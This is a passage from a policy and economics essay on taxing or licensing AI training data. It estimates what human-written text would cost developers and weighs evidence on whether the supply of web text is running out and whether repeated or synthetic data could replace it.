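In September 2026 Senator David Pocock revealed two options that the Australian government had proposed in confidential consultations. Under one, a company could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made deals with enough rights holders. Under the other, it would make deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, which could also grant access to the work of non-members in the same industry. Creators who objected would have to protect their work digitally. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan a text-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on", according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

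The first option would charge an entry fee, so a developer that had made enough deals could double its use of other Australian text without paying more. The cost under the second option would depend on whether the collecting societies charged by volume or agreed a flat fee.

Australia's existing law seems to have affected where companies train more than how much they train. Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal in 2026, but Information Age expects the company to run its models there and not train them unless the law changes.

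The table sets out these schemes as their supporters describe them.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | What the payment depends on | Rate | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Selling AI models in Europe | Revenue | 1 to 1.5% | Support culture and give developers legal certainty |
| Open Future | Selling access in the EU to models trained on public content | EU revenue from that access | Not set | Pay creators and keepers of public content, and open up training data |
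| Germany | Producing content in the EU that competes with human work | Output, by a method not yet specified | Not set | Give creators a share of the value that generative AI produces |
| India | Making money from models trained on protected works | Worldwide revenue from those models | Left to a committee | Pay creators and guarantee developers access |
| AI companies in Australia | A text-mining exception | Annual payments like a subscription | Not disclosed | Obtain the exception and support creators |
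| Australian government options | Training on Australian works | Deals with rights holders or collecting societies | Negotiated | Compensation and control for creators, and certainty for everyone |

### A tax that falls as developers document their data

Nick Vincent, who has written about sharing the profits from data since 2019, published a different kind of tax proposal in June 2026. He wants companies to pay for what they take from the "data commons", which includes Wikipedia, public code, web pages and the traces people leave when they use online services. An earlier report he worked on suggested estimating a company's dependence on such data from its number of users. He now proposes to start from how capable its models are, on the assumption that a more capable model has drawn more heavily on the commons.

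The state would presume that some share of a company's profits from AI came from the commons, and the company could reduce that share by showing that it had acquired its data fairly. Vincent gives the example of a system that earns $10 billion a year in rents, meaning profits above what a competitive market would allow. If the presumed share is 50%, the state can tax $5 billion. If the company shows that half of the data contribution behind its model's abilities came from licensed or otherwise fair sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion:

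Taxable amount = rents × presumed share × (1 − documented share)

To claim the reduction, a company would list its data sources, record how it acquired each one and supply evidence such as contracts. It would also report how much it had used each source at each stage of training. It would run experiments that leave out a source or change its proportion, to test whether that source contributed to the abilities in question. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and tax authorities would set the rules.

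The doubling test has an unusual result here, because doubling a company's data can raise the taxable amount, lower it or leave it unchanged. The company in Vincent's example has documented half of its data. Assuming for simplicity that every token contributes equally, doubling the data with scraped text cuts the documented share to a quarter and raises the taxable amount from $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion. Doubling it with licensed text raises the documented share to three quarters and cuts the taxable amount to $1.25 billion. But a company with no documented data is already taxable on the full $5 billion, so adding scraped text raises its tax only if the text increases its profits or makes the model capable enough for a higher rate.

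Vincent's tax, which he describes as "fully avoidable", would therefore push companies from scraped text towards licensed text. It would reduce the total amount of text they train on only if licensed text were expensive or scarce. It would also close a gap in ordinary data licences, because a company that trained on text written by another model would have to document that model's data too.

Vincent's tax is harder to assess than a tax per token because it requires a defensible explanation of why a model is good at something, not just a reliable count. He accepts that attribution will always be imperfect, since a model's ability comes from computing, better methods and the tools that developers attach to it, as well as from data. He also warns that the scheme would fail if companies gained control of the auditors.

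### Taxes on shares and on tokens produced

Senator Bernie Sanders also justifies taxing AI companies by pointing to the human knowledge behind their models. In June 2026 he released a bill for a one-time tax equal to half of a company's stock, payable in shares. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including those that run data centres, provide computing infrastructure or build advanced robots. The shares would go into a national fund to make annual payments to Americans.

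Doubling the training data would not change the proportion of stock a company owed. The bill counts a model towards "AI services" if the computing used to train it exceeds a threshold, so training on more text could matter only by pushing a model over that threshold. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them.

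The term "token tax" can also mislead, because it often refers to tokens a finished model processes for customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the term in a May 2025 interview with Axios. He suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model should go to the government for redistribution, which makes his token tax a revenue levy.

A fixed charge on every token a customer sends or receives would be a true use tax, similar to the tax on requests that Slesinsky proposed. It would slow AI development to the extent that higher prices reduced demand and left developers with less money for training. But it could also encourage them to train on more text. Many current models reach better answers by first writing out long chains of reasoning, and a use tax would make those tokens more expensive. Developers would have a reason to spend more on untaxed training so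 that their models needed fewer tokens to answer.

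## What training data would cost if developers had to pay

Whether a tax per token or a compulsory licence slowed developers would depend on its price, and scraped text has no established price. A government could base one on what it would cost to have people write the text again, what developers have paid in deals and settlements, or the harm that training does to others. These methods produce very different prices. The $10 per million tokens in the earlier comparison of instruments was only a round number, and most of the prices below are hundreds or thousands of times higher.

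A million tokens is about 750,000 words. *HarperCollins, Microsoft AI deal sets first public price for training data* puts the average adult trade book at 75,000 words, so a million tokens is roughly ten books.

### Paying people to write it again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the training datasets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They ignored the quality of the text and counted only words. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The price of a million tokens is then:

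($3.85 / 1,800) × 750,000 ≈ $1,600

They compared each dataset with the cost of training the model, which included hardware, energy and, for some models, staff salaries. In every case, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. They put the ratio at 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, although their summary gives a range of only 10 to 1,000.

They also looked at ten organisations that had recently trained large models. For eight, the dataset would have cost more than 10% of a year's revenue, and for three, more than the whole year's revenue. These shares go out of date quickly. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites reports that Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

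Kandpal and Raffel consider their estimate very low. It assumes a writing speed of thirty words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves no time for thought, research or editing. At that rate, they would have finished their own paper in about two hours, and a novelist would complete a 70,000-word novel in 39 hours for $150. By this method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. At that cost, a million tokens would come to about $600,000. Kandpal and Raffel add that developers increasingly favour educational text, which is expensive to write.

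The estimate may also overstate what any one developer would pay. Kandpal and Raffel charge each model the full cost of writing its dataset, even though many models learned from the same web pages. One company's use of a text does not stop another from using it, a property that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) call nonrivalry in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, so ten developers could commission a dataset together and each pay a tenth of the cost. A developer would also have no reason to pay for a new page if it could buy an existing one for less.

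Kandpal and Raffel discuss the view that developers owe writers nothing because a model learns from text as a person does. In their example, a software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, makes her company's products much faster and gets a raise. Few people would say that she owes the blogger a share of the raise. This argument about fairness has little force against a tax meant to slow AI development, because such a tax does not depend on developers owing anyone. Kandpal and Raffel also mention the worry that only the richest companies could afford to pay, which applies to a tax as much as to a licence.

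### The settlement over pirated books

The best-documented payment for text is the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before lawyers' fees and other costs. If the average work is 75,000 words long, the payment works out to $31,000 per million tokens, about 19 times the minimum-wage rate.

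The amount reflects copyright law more than the books' contribution to a model. Martínez-Olguín observed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that $3,000 a work is four times $750, the legal minimum for ordinary infringement. American law sets these damages per work, regardless of length. A 300,000-word textbook therefore earns the same $3,100 as a short novel, or about $7,800 per million tokens for the textbook.

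The settlement also did not give Anthropic permission to train. The authors gave up their claims over past copying but kept any claims over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Alsup had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the $1.5 billion is better understood as payment for using pirate libraries.

Anthropic had meanwhile found a much cheaper way to get books. According to Tech Brew (2026), it spent tens of millions of dollars on used books, cut off their spines and scanned the pages. A Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions* says that the company processed millions of books in about a year. The cost per book is not public, but $10 would fit those figures. That would be $100 per million tokens, less than a three-hundredth of the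 settlement rate.

### What licensing deals pay

In November 2024, HarperCollins offered selected nonfiction titles to a company reported to be Microsoft for $5,000 a book, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). It is one of the few deals with a clear price per work. The licence lasts three years, and authors who opt in split the fee with the publisher. For a book of average length, the fee works out to $50,000 per million tokens, or about $17,000 per million tokens for each year of the licence.

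News deals involve more money, but their price per word is harder to calculate. OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp, worth more than $250 million, was still the largest disclosed content licence in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp has since agreed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. The companies have not disclosed how many words either deal covers.

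The price per token in the New York Times' deal with Amazon depends heavily on which articles the deal covers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the deal at $20 million to $25 million a year. The legal scholar Matthew Sag cites a calculation that the newspaper would need 316,000 years to write 15 trillion tokens, which implies that it publishes about 47 million a year. If Amazon is paying only for new articles, the price is between $420,000 and $530,000 per million tokens. If it is paying for everything the paper would have published at that rate since 1851, the price is between $2,400 and $3,000 per million.

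Text without a famous name attached sells for much less. Daniela Braga, who runs the data company Defined.ai, told Reuters that the market rate was a tenth of a cent per word, according to The Star's *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (2024). That is $750 per million tokens, less than half of what Kandpal and Raffel would pay someone to type it.

### Why an ordinary web page has no market price

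Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* and found that 57 did not disclose an amount. The other 16 added up to $677.3 million, but there is no way to know whether these 16 are typical.

Even public prices often cover something other than permission to train. Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue an AI company for copying them, so Sag thinks Google and OpenAI are mainly paying Reddit for reliable access. News publishers also sell access to paywalled articles and the right to summarise them in a chatbot's answers. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that developers sign deals to avoid lawsuits, in which case part of the fee is a kind of insurance.

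Training also makes up less of these deals than it used to, according to Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals and is interviewed in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Media and the Machine's *Reddit’s New AI Licensing Deal Shows How Content Co.s Get Paid Next* describes early agreements as mostly flat annual fees of $5 million to $60 million that seemed weighted towards training. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective scheme that takes into account how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the source (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Developers looking for training data increasingly want private material such as work emails. "AI labs have already scraped the entire internet," the head of the data broker Protege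 said in a Financial News report (2026).

Sag argues that text is valuable in bulk but that any single work adds approximately nothing to a model. OpenAI could put a value on the whole archive of a magazine group like Condé Nast, but negotiating with each article's writer would not be worthwhile. At Braga's rate, a 500-word page would earn 50 cents, which is below the $1 minimum for a direct deposit from ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters.

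Publishers have tried to create a market for ordinary web pages. More than 1,500 media organisations have endorsed a standard that lets websites charge AI companies for each crawl, but no major AI company had signed up by early 2026, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *A boarded-up high street*. The institute attributes this mainly to the difficulty of telling who is scraping a page.

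A law that required payment would change these prices, and the direction is hard to predict. Developers can currently scrape most pages for free, which gives them a strong bargaining position. If they needed permission, the owner of an unusual archive could ask for more. But most pages have close substitutes, and their owners might undercut one another until the price was near zero.

### The bill for 15 trillion tokens

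Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to 150 million average books. The table shows what a dataset of that size would cost at each price.

| Basis for the price | Price per million tokens | Bill for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning used books, at an assumed $10 each | $100 | $1.5 billion |
| Broker's rate for text, 2024 | $750 | $11 billion |
| Typing at the median minimum wage | $1,600 | $24 billion |
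| Anthropic settlement | $31,000 | $470 billion |
| HarperCollins licence, three years | $50,000 | $750 billion |
| New York Times–Amazon deal, one year | $2,400 to $530,000 | $36 billion to $7.9 trillion |
| Writing at *Britannica*'s actual cost | $600,000 | $9 trillion |

The higher figures are not realistic forecasts, because nobody would pay a publisher's highest rate for 15 trillion tokens of web pages. More recent datasets are larger, which would raise every bill. For the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each would be 2.2 times as high, and the minimum-wage bill would be $53 billion.

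Sammet and Wale's proposed tax falls within this range. It would charge $1 billion for GPT-3, which was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. That is about $3,300 per million tokens, twice the minimum-wage rate.

Some of these bills look affordable next to what frontier developers already spend on computing. Smalera cites a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI, which is part of SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year, though some of that computing may go to serving customers rather than training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX could be worth tens of billions of dollars over three years. The broker's rate would add $11 billion, less than one year's payments under the contract Smalera cites.

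Anthropic's spending on training is less certain. *Private Company Research Note*, an unofficial compilation, puts it at $4.1 billion for 2025, based on leaked documents. If that is right, the minimum-wage bill would be nearly six times a full year's training budget. This multiple is smaller than any in Kandpal and Raffel's study, partly because they compared each dataset's cost with that of a single training run.

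The largest technology companies could pay more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026. Paying for one dataset would cost about 3% of that at minimum wage, 63% at the settlement rate and slightly more than all of it at the HarperCollins rate.

The cost also depends on how often developers have to pay. A developer that bought permanent rights to a dataset could use it for several generations of models, lowering the cost per model each time. With a three-year licence, it would have to renew to keep using the data. Under a tax on each training run, it would pay for the same text again whenever it trained a new model from scratch.

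### Putting a price on the harm

The rate of a corrective tax is supposed to equal the harm that training does to other people, so it would not depend on any of these prices. To set the rate for the risk of catastrophe, an economist would need to know how much a training run raises the risk, how bad the catastrophe would be and how much of the added risk is due to the text.

Nobody has credible figures for the cost of a catastrophe or for how much a training run raises its probability, and the estimated harm depends heavily on both. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion and a run on 15 trillion tokens raises its probability by one in a million, the expected harm is $1 billion, or $67 per million tokens. If the run raises the probability by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $67,000 per million tokens. The first figure is lower than every price in the table and the second is higher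 than the Anthropic settlement, but economists have no record of past catastrophes of this kind, so they can't judge which is closer to the truth.

The link between text and ability should be the easiest part to measure, but it has not been measured. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas would ideally start with data on which datasets each company uses, how well its models perform and how much revenue they bring in, but this data is not public. A tax office could demand it, but would still face the attribution problem that Vincent acknowledges.

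The calculation would also have to include AI's benefits to people who do not pay for it, such as patients who benefit from a faster cure. Someone who thinks the risk is small and these benefits are large could get a negative number, which would imply a subsidy for training data.

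## How much human text there is, and in what sense it is exhausted

A charge on text affects developers more if they cannot find more text elsewhere, and several prominent people in AI have said that the supply is running out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an AI conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining as developers knew it would end. A month later, Elon Musk said that AI companies had already used up nearly all human knowledge for training. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) repeats the idea and compares human text to a fossil fuel. According to Data Stewards, a blog on data policy, Stanford University's yearly AI Index report also describes growing concern about peak data.

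Whether they are right depends on what exhaustion means. It could be any of four things:

- Developers have already trained on every useful public page.
- Developers' demand for text is growing faster than people write it.
- Website owners are closing their pages to AI companies.
- AI writes a growing share of new pages.

There is strong evidence that demand is outgrowing supply and that AI is writing more of the web. Owners are also closing access, mainly on news and other popular sites. The evidence that developers have used every useful page is much weaker.

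### Counting the pages

The best-known estimate of the supply of human text comes from *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, published in 2022 and revised in 2024.

Nobody can count the pages on the web directly, so "Will we run out of data?" estimates how many are in Google's index. It compares the share of pages containing a given word in a large web sample with the number of results Google reports for that word. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from 100 words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The results also depended on the source of the counts, as Google's API reported about twice as many results as its website.

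From Common Crawl's archive, they estimated that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text. The central figures then give:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

They then ran a simulation that varied each figure across its plausible range. It gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the page count.

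The index leaves out private messages and most of what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole internet holds about 3,100 trillion tokens of text, but they doubt that developers could use much of the private text, because training on it would violate its writers' privacy and rival companies hold different parts of it.

### From raw text to 300 trillion tokens

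Much of the text on the web is spam, boilerplate or copies of other pages. To estimate how much is useful, Villalobos and colleagues looked at experiments in which researchers discarded more and more text and checked whether their models got worse. In one experiment, the best model came from keeping only a tenth of the original Common Crawl data, and training on the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of web text is useful once duplicates are removed. If the figure is 20%, about 100 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens are useful.

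The estimate then goes back up because a model also learns from rereading the same text. Villalobos and colleagues relied on an earlier study, which found that repetition could be equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much text. They lowered the upper limit to 5 because reaching 15 would take an inefficient number of passes. At a factor of 3, 100 trillion tokens count as 300 trillion.

Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives an "effective" stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. These are not 300 trillion tokens of different text. By this arithmetic, the useful text counted once comes to roughly a third of that.

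The estimate has changed a lot before. In 2022, the same group put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and, according to Epoch AI, expected developers to use it up by 2024. The group had assumed that about half of any good dataset had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. Others then showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those sources, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Allowing for repeated use of the same text raised it another two to five times.

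*International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the older number, putting the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens, and describes training datasets as approaching that limit. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than three times that amount, though some of them may have come from outside the public web or been generated by models.

These estimates differ mainly in how good a page has to be to count. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens, changing only details of the program that selected the pages. Scores on a general knowledge exam ranged from 35% to 44%. A better filter might therefore make a smaller stock of text more useful, or show that pages a developer used to throw away are worth keeping.

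### How much of it is in Common Crawl

Li and colleagues also released what was then the largest public collection of raw training text. It contains everything Common Crawl gathered before 2023, about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. These tokens are unfiltered and include many copies of the same pages, so the total is not directly comparable to Epoch AI's 300 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues found only about 75 billion different web addresses in the Common Crawl archive, and estimated that it holds about 130 trillion tokens of text.

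| What the figure counts | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality public text, by the narrower standard | 10 trillion | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | DeepSeek |
| Common Crawl, raw | 130 trillion | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Common Crawl before 2023, raw and with repeated captures | 240 trillion | Li and colleagues |
| Useful indexed text, with an allowance for repetition | 300 trillion | Epoch AI |
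| Google's index, raw | 510 trillion | Villalobos and colleagues |
| The whole internet, including private text | 3,100 trillion | Villalobos and colleagues |

If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are worth training on, the archive holds 13 trillion to 52 trillion useful tokens. The size of DeepSeek's dataset falls within that range. A developer that relies on the free archive may therefore have nearly run out of useful text, and in that narrow sense Sutskever and Musk could be right. But Google's index holds about four times as much raw text as Common Crawl, and a company with its own crawler can collect more than the archive contains.

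### When one training run would need it all

Villalobos and colleagues next asked when a developer would want a dataset as large as the whole effective stock. They forecast demand in two ways and gave each equal weight.

One method extended the past trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, datasets had grown about 2.4 times a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens by the end. The other method started from a forecast of computing power. With 20 tokens for every parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a run with C operations needs this many tokens:

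D = √(20C / 6)

At 5 × 10²⁸ operations, D is about 400 trillion. The group expected developers to reach that level in 2028, which is also its median date for full use of the stock (80% interval 2026 to 2032).

The date comes sooner if developers overtrain their models by exceeding the recommended 20-to-1 ratio. At five times that ratio, they would use the full stock by 2027, and at a hundred times, they would have used it by 2025.

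Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here", but the paper concludes that developers will probably get around the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. In a simplified model, Epoch AI also found that developers could keep training larger AI models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens and gain as much as they would from up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

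### How the forecast stands in late 2026

No disclosed dataset comes near 300 trillion tokens. Meta's 15 trillion for Llama 3 was among the largest known when the forecast came out, and DeepSeek's 33 trillion is among the largest disclosed since. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, including synthetic question-and-answer pairs, for a model released in August. Under the forecast's historical trend, the largest datasets of 2026 would have had nearly 60 trillion. If datasets grew 2.4 times a year from DeepSeek's figure, they would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years, well within the forecast's original range of dates.

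But DeepSeek's training suggests that the forecast may underestimate how much text a given amount of compute needs. Pretraining V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, counting only the parameters used for each token. The forecast's formula implies fewer than 6 trillion tokens for that much compute, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a run with about 80 times DeepSeek's compute would need 300 trillion tokens. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50 times DeepSeek's. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their token counts, so outsiders do not know whether they use as much text for their compute as DeepSeek does.

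Demand for human text also shows signs of weakening. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor, although each earlier GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Developers have moved part of their computing to reinforcement learning, which needs far less human text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written material for its reasoning training, from which it generated trillions of its own.

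That report keeps the 2024 estimate of the stock, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but finds that datasets have been growing faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year. Epoch AI considers it plausible that developers will exhaust public human text before 2027, but does not expect this to stop them from training larger models before 2030, because they can use synthetic data and images, video and audio.

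### Why a larger stock would not last much longer

Growth rates are evidence that demand for text is outgrowing supply, whatever the size of the web. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples each year. These two rates exaggerate the mismatch, since under the 20-to-1 ratio a developer with four times the compute needs only twice the text. Even so, after five years the compute would have grown about 1,000-fold and the text needed 32-fold, while the text available would have grown by 16%.

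The 3% figure is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues took it from Villalobos and colleagues, who give a range of 0 to 10% a year. The number of pages in Google's index had stayed roughly level for a decade, even though people keep adding pages. One explanation is that old pages disappear almost as fast as new ones arrive, since between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Another is that Google limits the size of its index and drops the least useful pages. Villalobos and colleagues also used a separate method, based on internet users, to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. That would be 6 to 16% of all the text on the internet, but much of it is private.

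Even 16% annual growth is slow compared with demand that more than doubles each year. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger than Epoch AI's estimate would last only another 2.6 years. Hiring people to write more would not close the gap either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

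### Websites that turn AI crawlers away

Some web text exists but is off limits to AI developers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 websites behind three popular training datasets made from Common Crawl. It used an internet archive to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service monthly from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's text as restricted if the robots.txt file completely blocked at least one of the main AI developers or web archives.

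Such sites' share of the tokens in the three datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the roughly 4,000 sites that supplied the most text, the share rose much more, from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites had the largest restricted share, at nearly 45% of their tokens, up from 3% a year earlier.

These totals include every site that blocked even one crawler, so any single developer lost less than they suggest. Among the largest sources in one of the datasets, owners had blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of the tokens, Anthropic from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%.

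Terms of service were far stricter than robots.txt files, restricting the use of between 45% and 55% of the tokens, but most crawlers ignore them. Under the refitted scaling law, if developers honoured only robots.txt and had 6% less text, the part of the model's loss due to limited data would rise by about 2%. If courts enforced the terms of service and developers had half as much text, it would rise by 29%. The formula counts all tokens equally, so it probably understates the damage from losing good sources.

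Longpre and colleagues expected robots.txt files to restrict another 2 to 4% of all tokens by April 2025. Later studies counted sites rather than tokens, so they cannot confirm that figure, but they do show owners adding restrictions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 13.4% of the 100,000 most popular websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top 1,000. Common Crawl's crawler was blocked by 9.5%. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their block lists up to May 2025, and that 27 of them had switched from explicitly allowing an AI crawler to banning it. Misinformation sites mostly left their robots.txt files unchanged. A developer that obeys robots.txt may therefore get less text and a worse mix of it.

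Smaller businesses behave differently. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) checked 569 startup websites in October 2026 and found that 82.1% mentioned none of 14 AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Only three blocked a crawler that collects pages for AI search. Startups want customers to find them through chatbots, so they are probably more open to AI crawlers than most sites.

A site can use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away in future, but this does not delete the copies that developers and Common Crawl already hold. Blocking crawlers therefore mostly deprives developers of the site's newer pages.

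### Pages written by AI

New pages are also less likely to contain human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

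Programs that detect AI writing flag some human pages and miss some AI pages, and the study corrected for both errors. Hardly anyone was publishing AI-written pages before 2022, so almost every page a detector flags from those years is flagged wrongly. Tests on texts of known origin measured how many AI-written pages the detectors miss. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 60% of AI pages. If it flags 15% of the web, the true share of AI pages is (15 − 1) / (60 − 1), or about 24%.

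A Pew Research Center survey, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower number, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. It used one of the same detectors but reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for errors. It also looked for pages that AI had written or substantially edited, rather than pages with any AI editing. The restriction to English does not explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. Their estimate is the better guide to the whole web because it covers every language and allows for missed pages.

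The AI share is higher among recent pages, which matter most for future supply. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, and cites another study that found the same figure for newly published websites. The share of new text may have a ceiling, as Visokay and colleagues cite research by the company Graphite in which the AI share of new English articles stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. The share across the whole web could still rise for years as newer pages replace old ones.

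AI-written pages make new human writing harder to find, but they do not reduce the human text that already exists. Li and colleagues' 240 trillion tokens all date from before 2023, and developers can keep using them. If text grows by 3% a year and AI writes a third of the new pages, human text grows by about 2%.

Separating human text from AI text is not simple. AI text is most common on small, poorly connected websites, at 27.5% of pages, and least common on the most central ones, at 11.6%. Keeping only pages from well-connected sites could therefore reduce the share of AI text, but it might not produce a better model. Li and colleagues tried a similar filter on older data, keeping the top 20% of pages by a measure of how many important sites link to them, and their model did slightly worse than one trained without the filter. AI-edited text may also be good training data, in which case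 a developer would gain little by removing it.

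## What developers can use in place of new web text

The case for slowing AI by charging for data assumes that developers could not cheaply replace the text they gave up. They could try to replace it by training on the same text more than once, having models write new text, or obtaining human writing that crawlers do not reach. Experiments suggest that repetition and model-written text would make up for a moderate cut in the supply at little cost. It is much less clear whether they could make up for losing nearly all of it.

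### Training on the same text more than once

Before 2023, most developers trained a large language model on each page only once, in a single pass over the dataset called an epoch. A model trained on the same pages too many times starts to memorise them, which doesn't help it predict pages it hasn't seen.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* to measure how repeating training data affects performance. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 178 billion tokens once each. Another model of the same size was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, a quarter of the text, and its loss was only 0.5% higher. Further epochs kept helping up to about 16, after which the gains faded quickly.

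They fitted a formula for D′, the amount of new text that would do as much good as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R\*))

Developers can train on the same text more than once, though each additional pass adds less. Four passes are estimated to be worth as much as a single pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen passes as much as a single pass over 10.5 times as much. The estimated limit is 16 times, however often the text is repeated.

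Combining this formula with the refitted scaling law gives a rough estimate of how well repeating text would protect a developer from a charge on data. In the table, the developer loses part of its text and either trains once on what is left or repeats it until it reaches the number of training tokens originally planned, which takes as much computing as the original plan.

| Share of text lost | Epochs needed to make up the total | Rise in data penalty without repetition | Rise in data penalty with repetition |
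|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 29% | 0.6% |
| Three quarters | 4 | 66% | 3% |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 132% | 10% |

These figures probably slightly overstate how well repetition can replace lost text, because developers already repeat some of their best text. They are also based on the assumption that the lost text was no better than the rest.

Later experiments support the finding about early epochs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared runs on repeated text with runs on new text and found that a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average worth of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300. Since many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, they may be able to repeat their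 text more than the older advice suggests.

How a developer repeats text also matters. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating the whole dataset from start to finish worked far better than repeating each part several times in a row. Code, which is more predictable than prose, tolerated less repetition than books.

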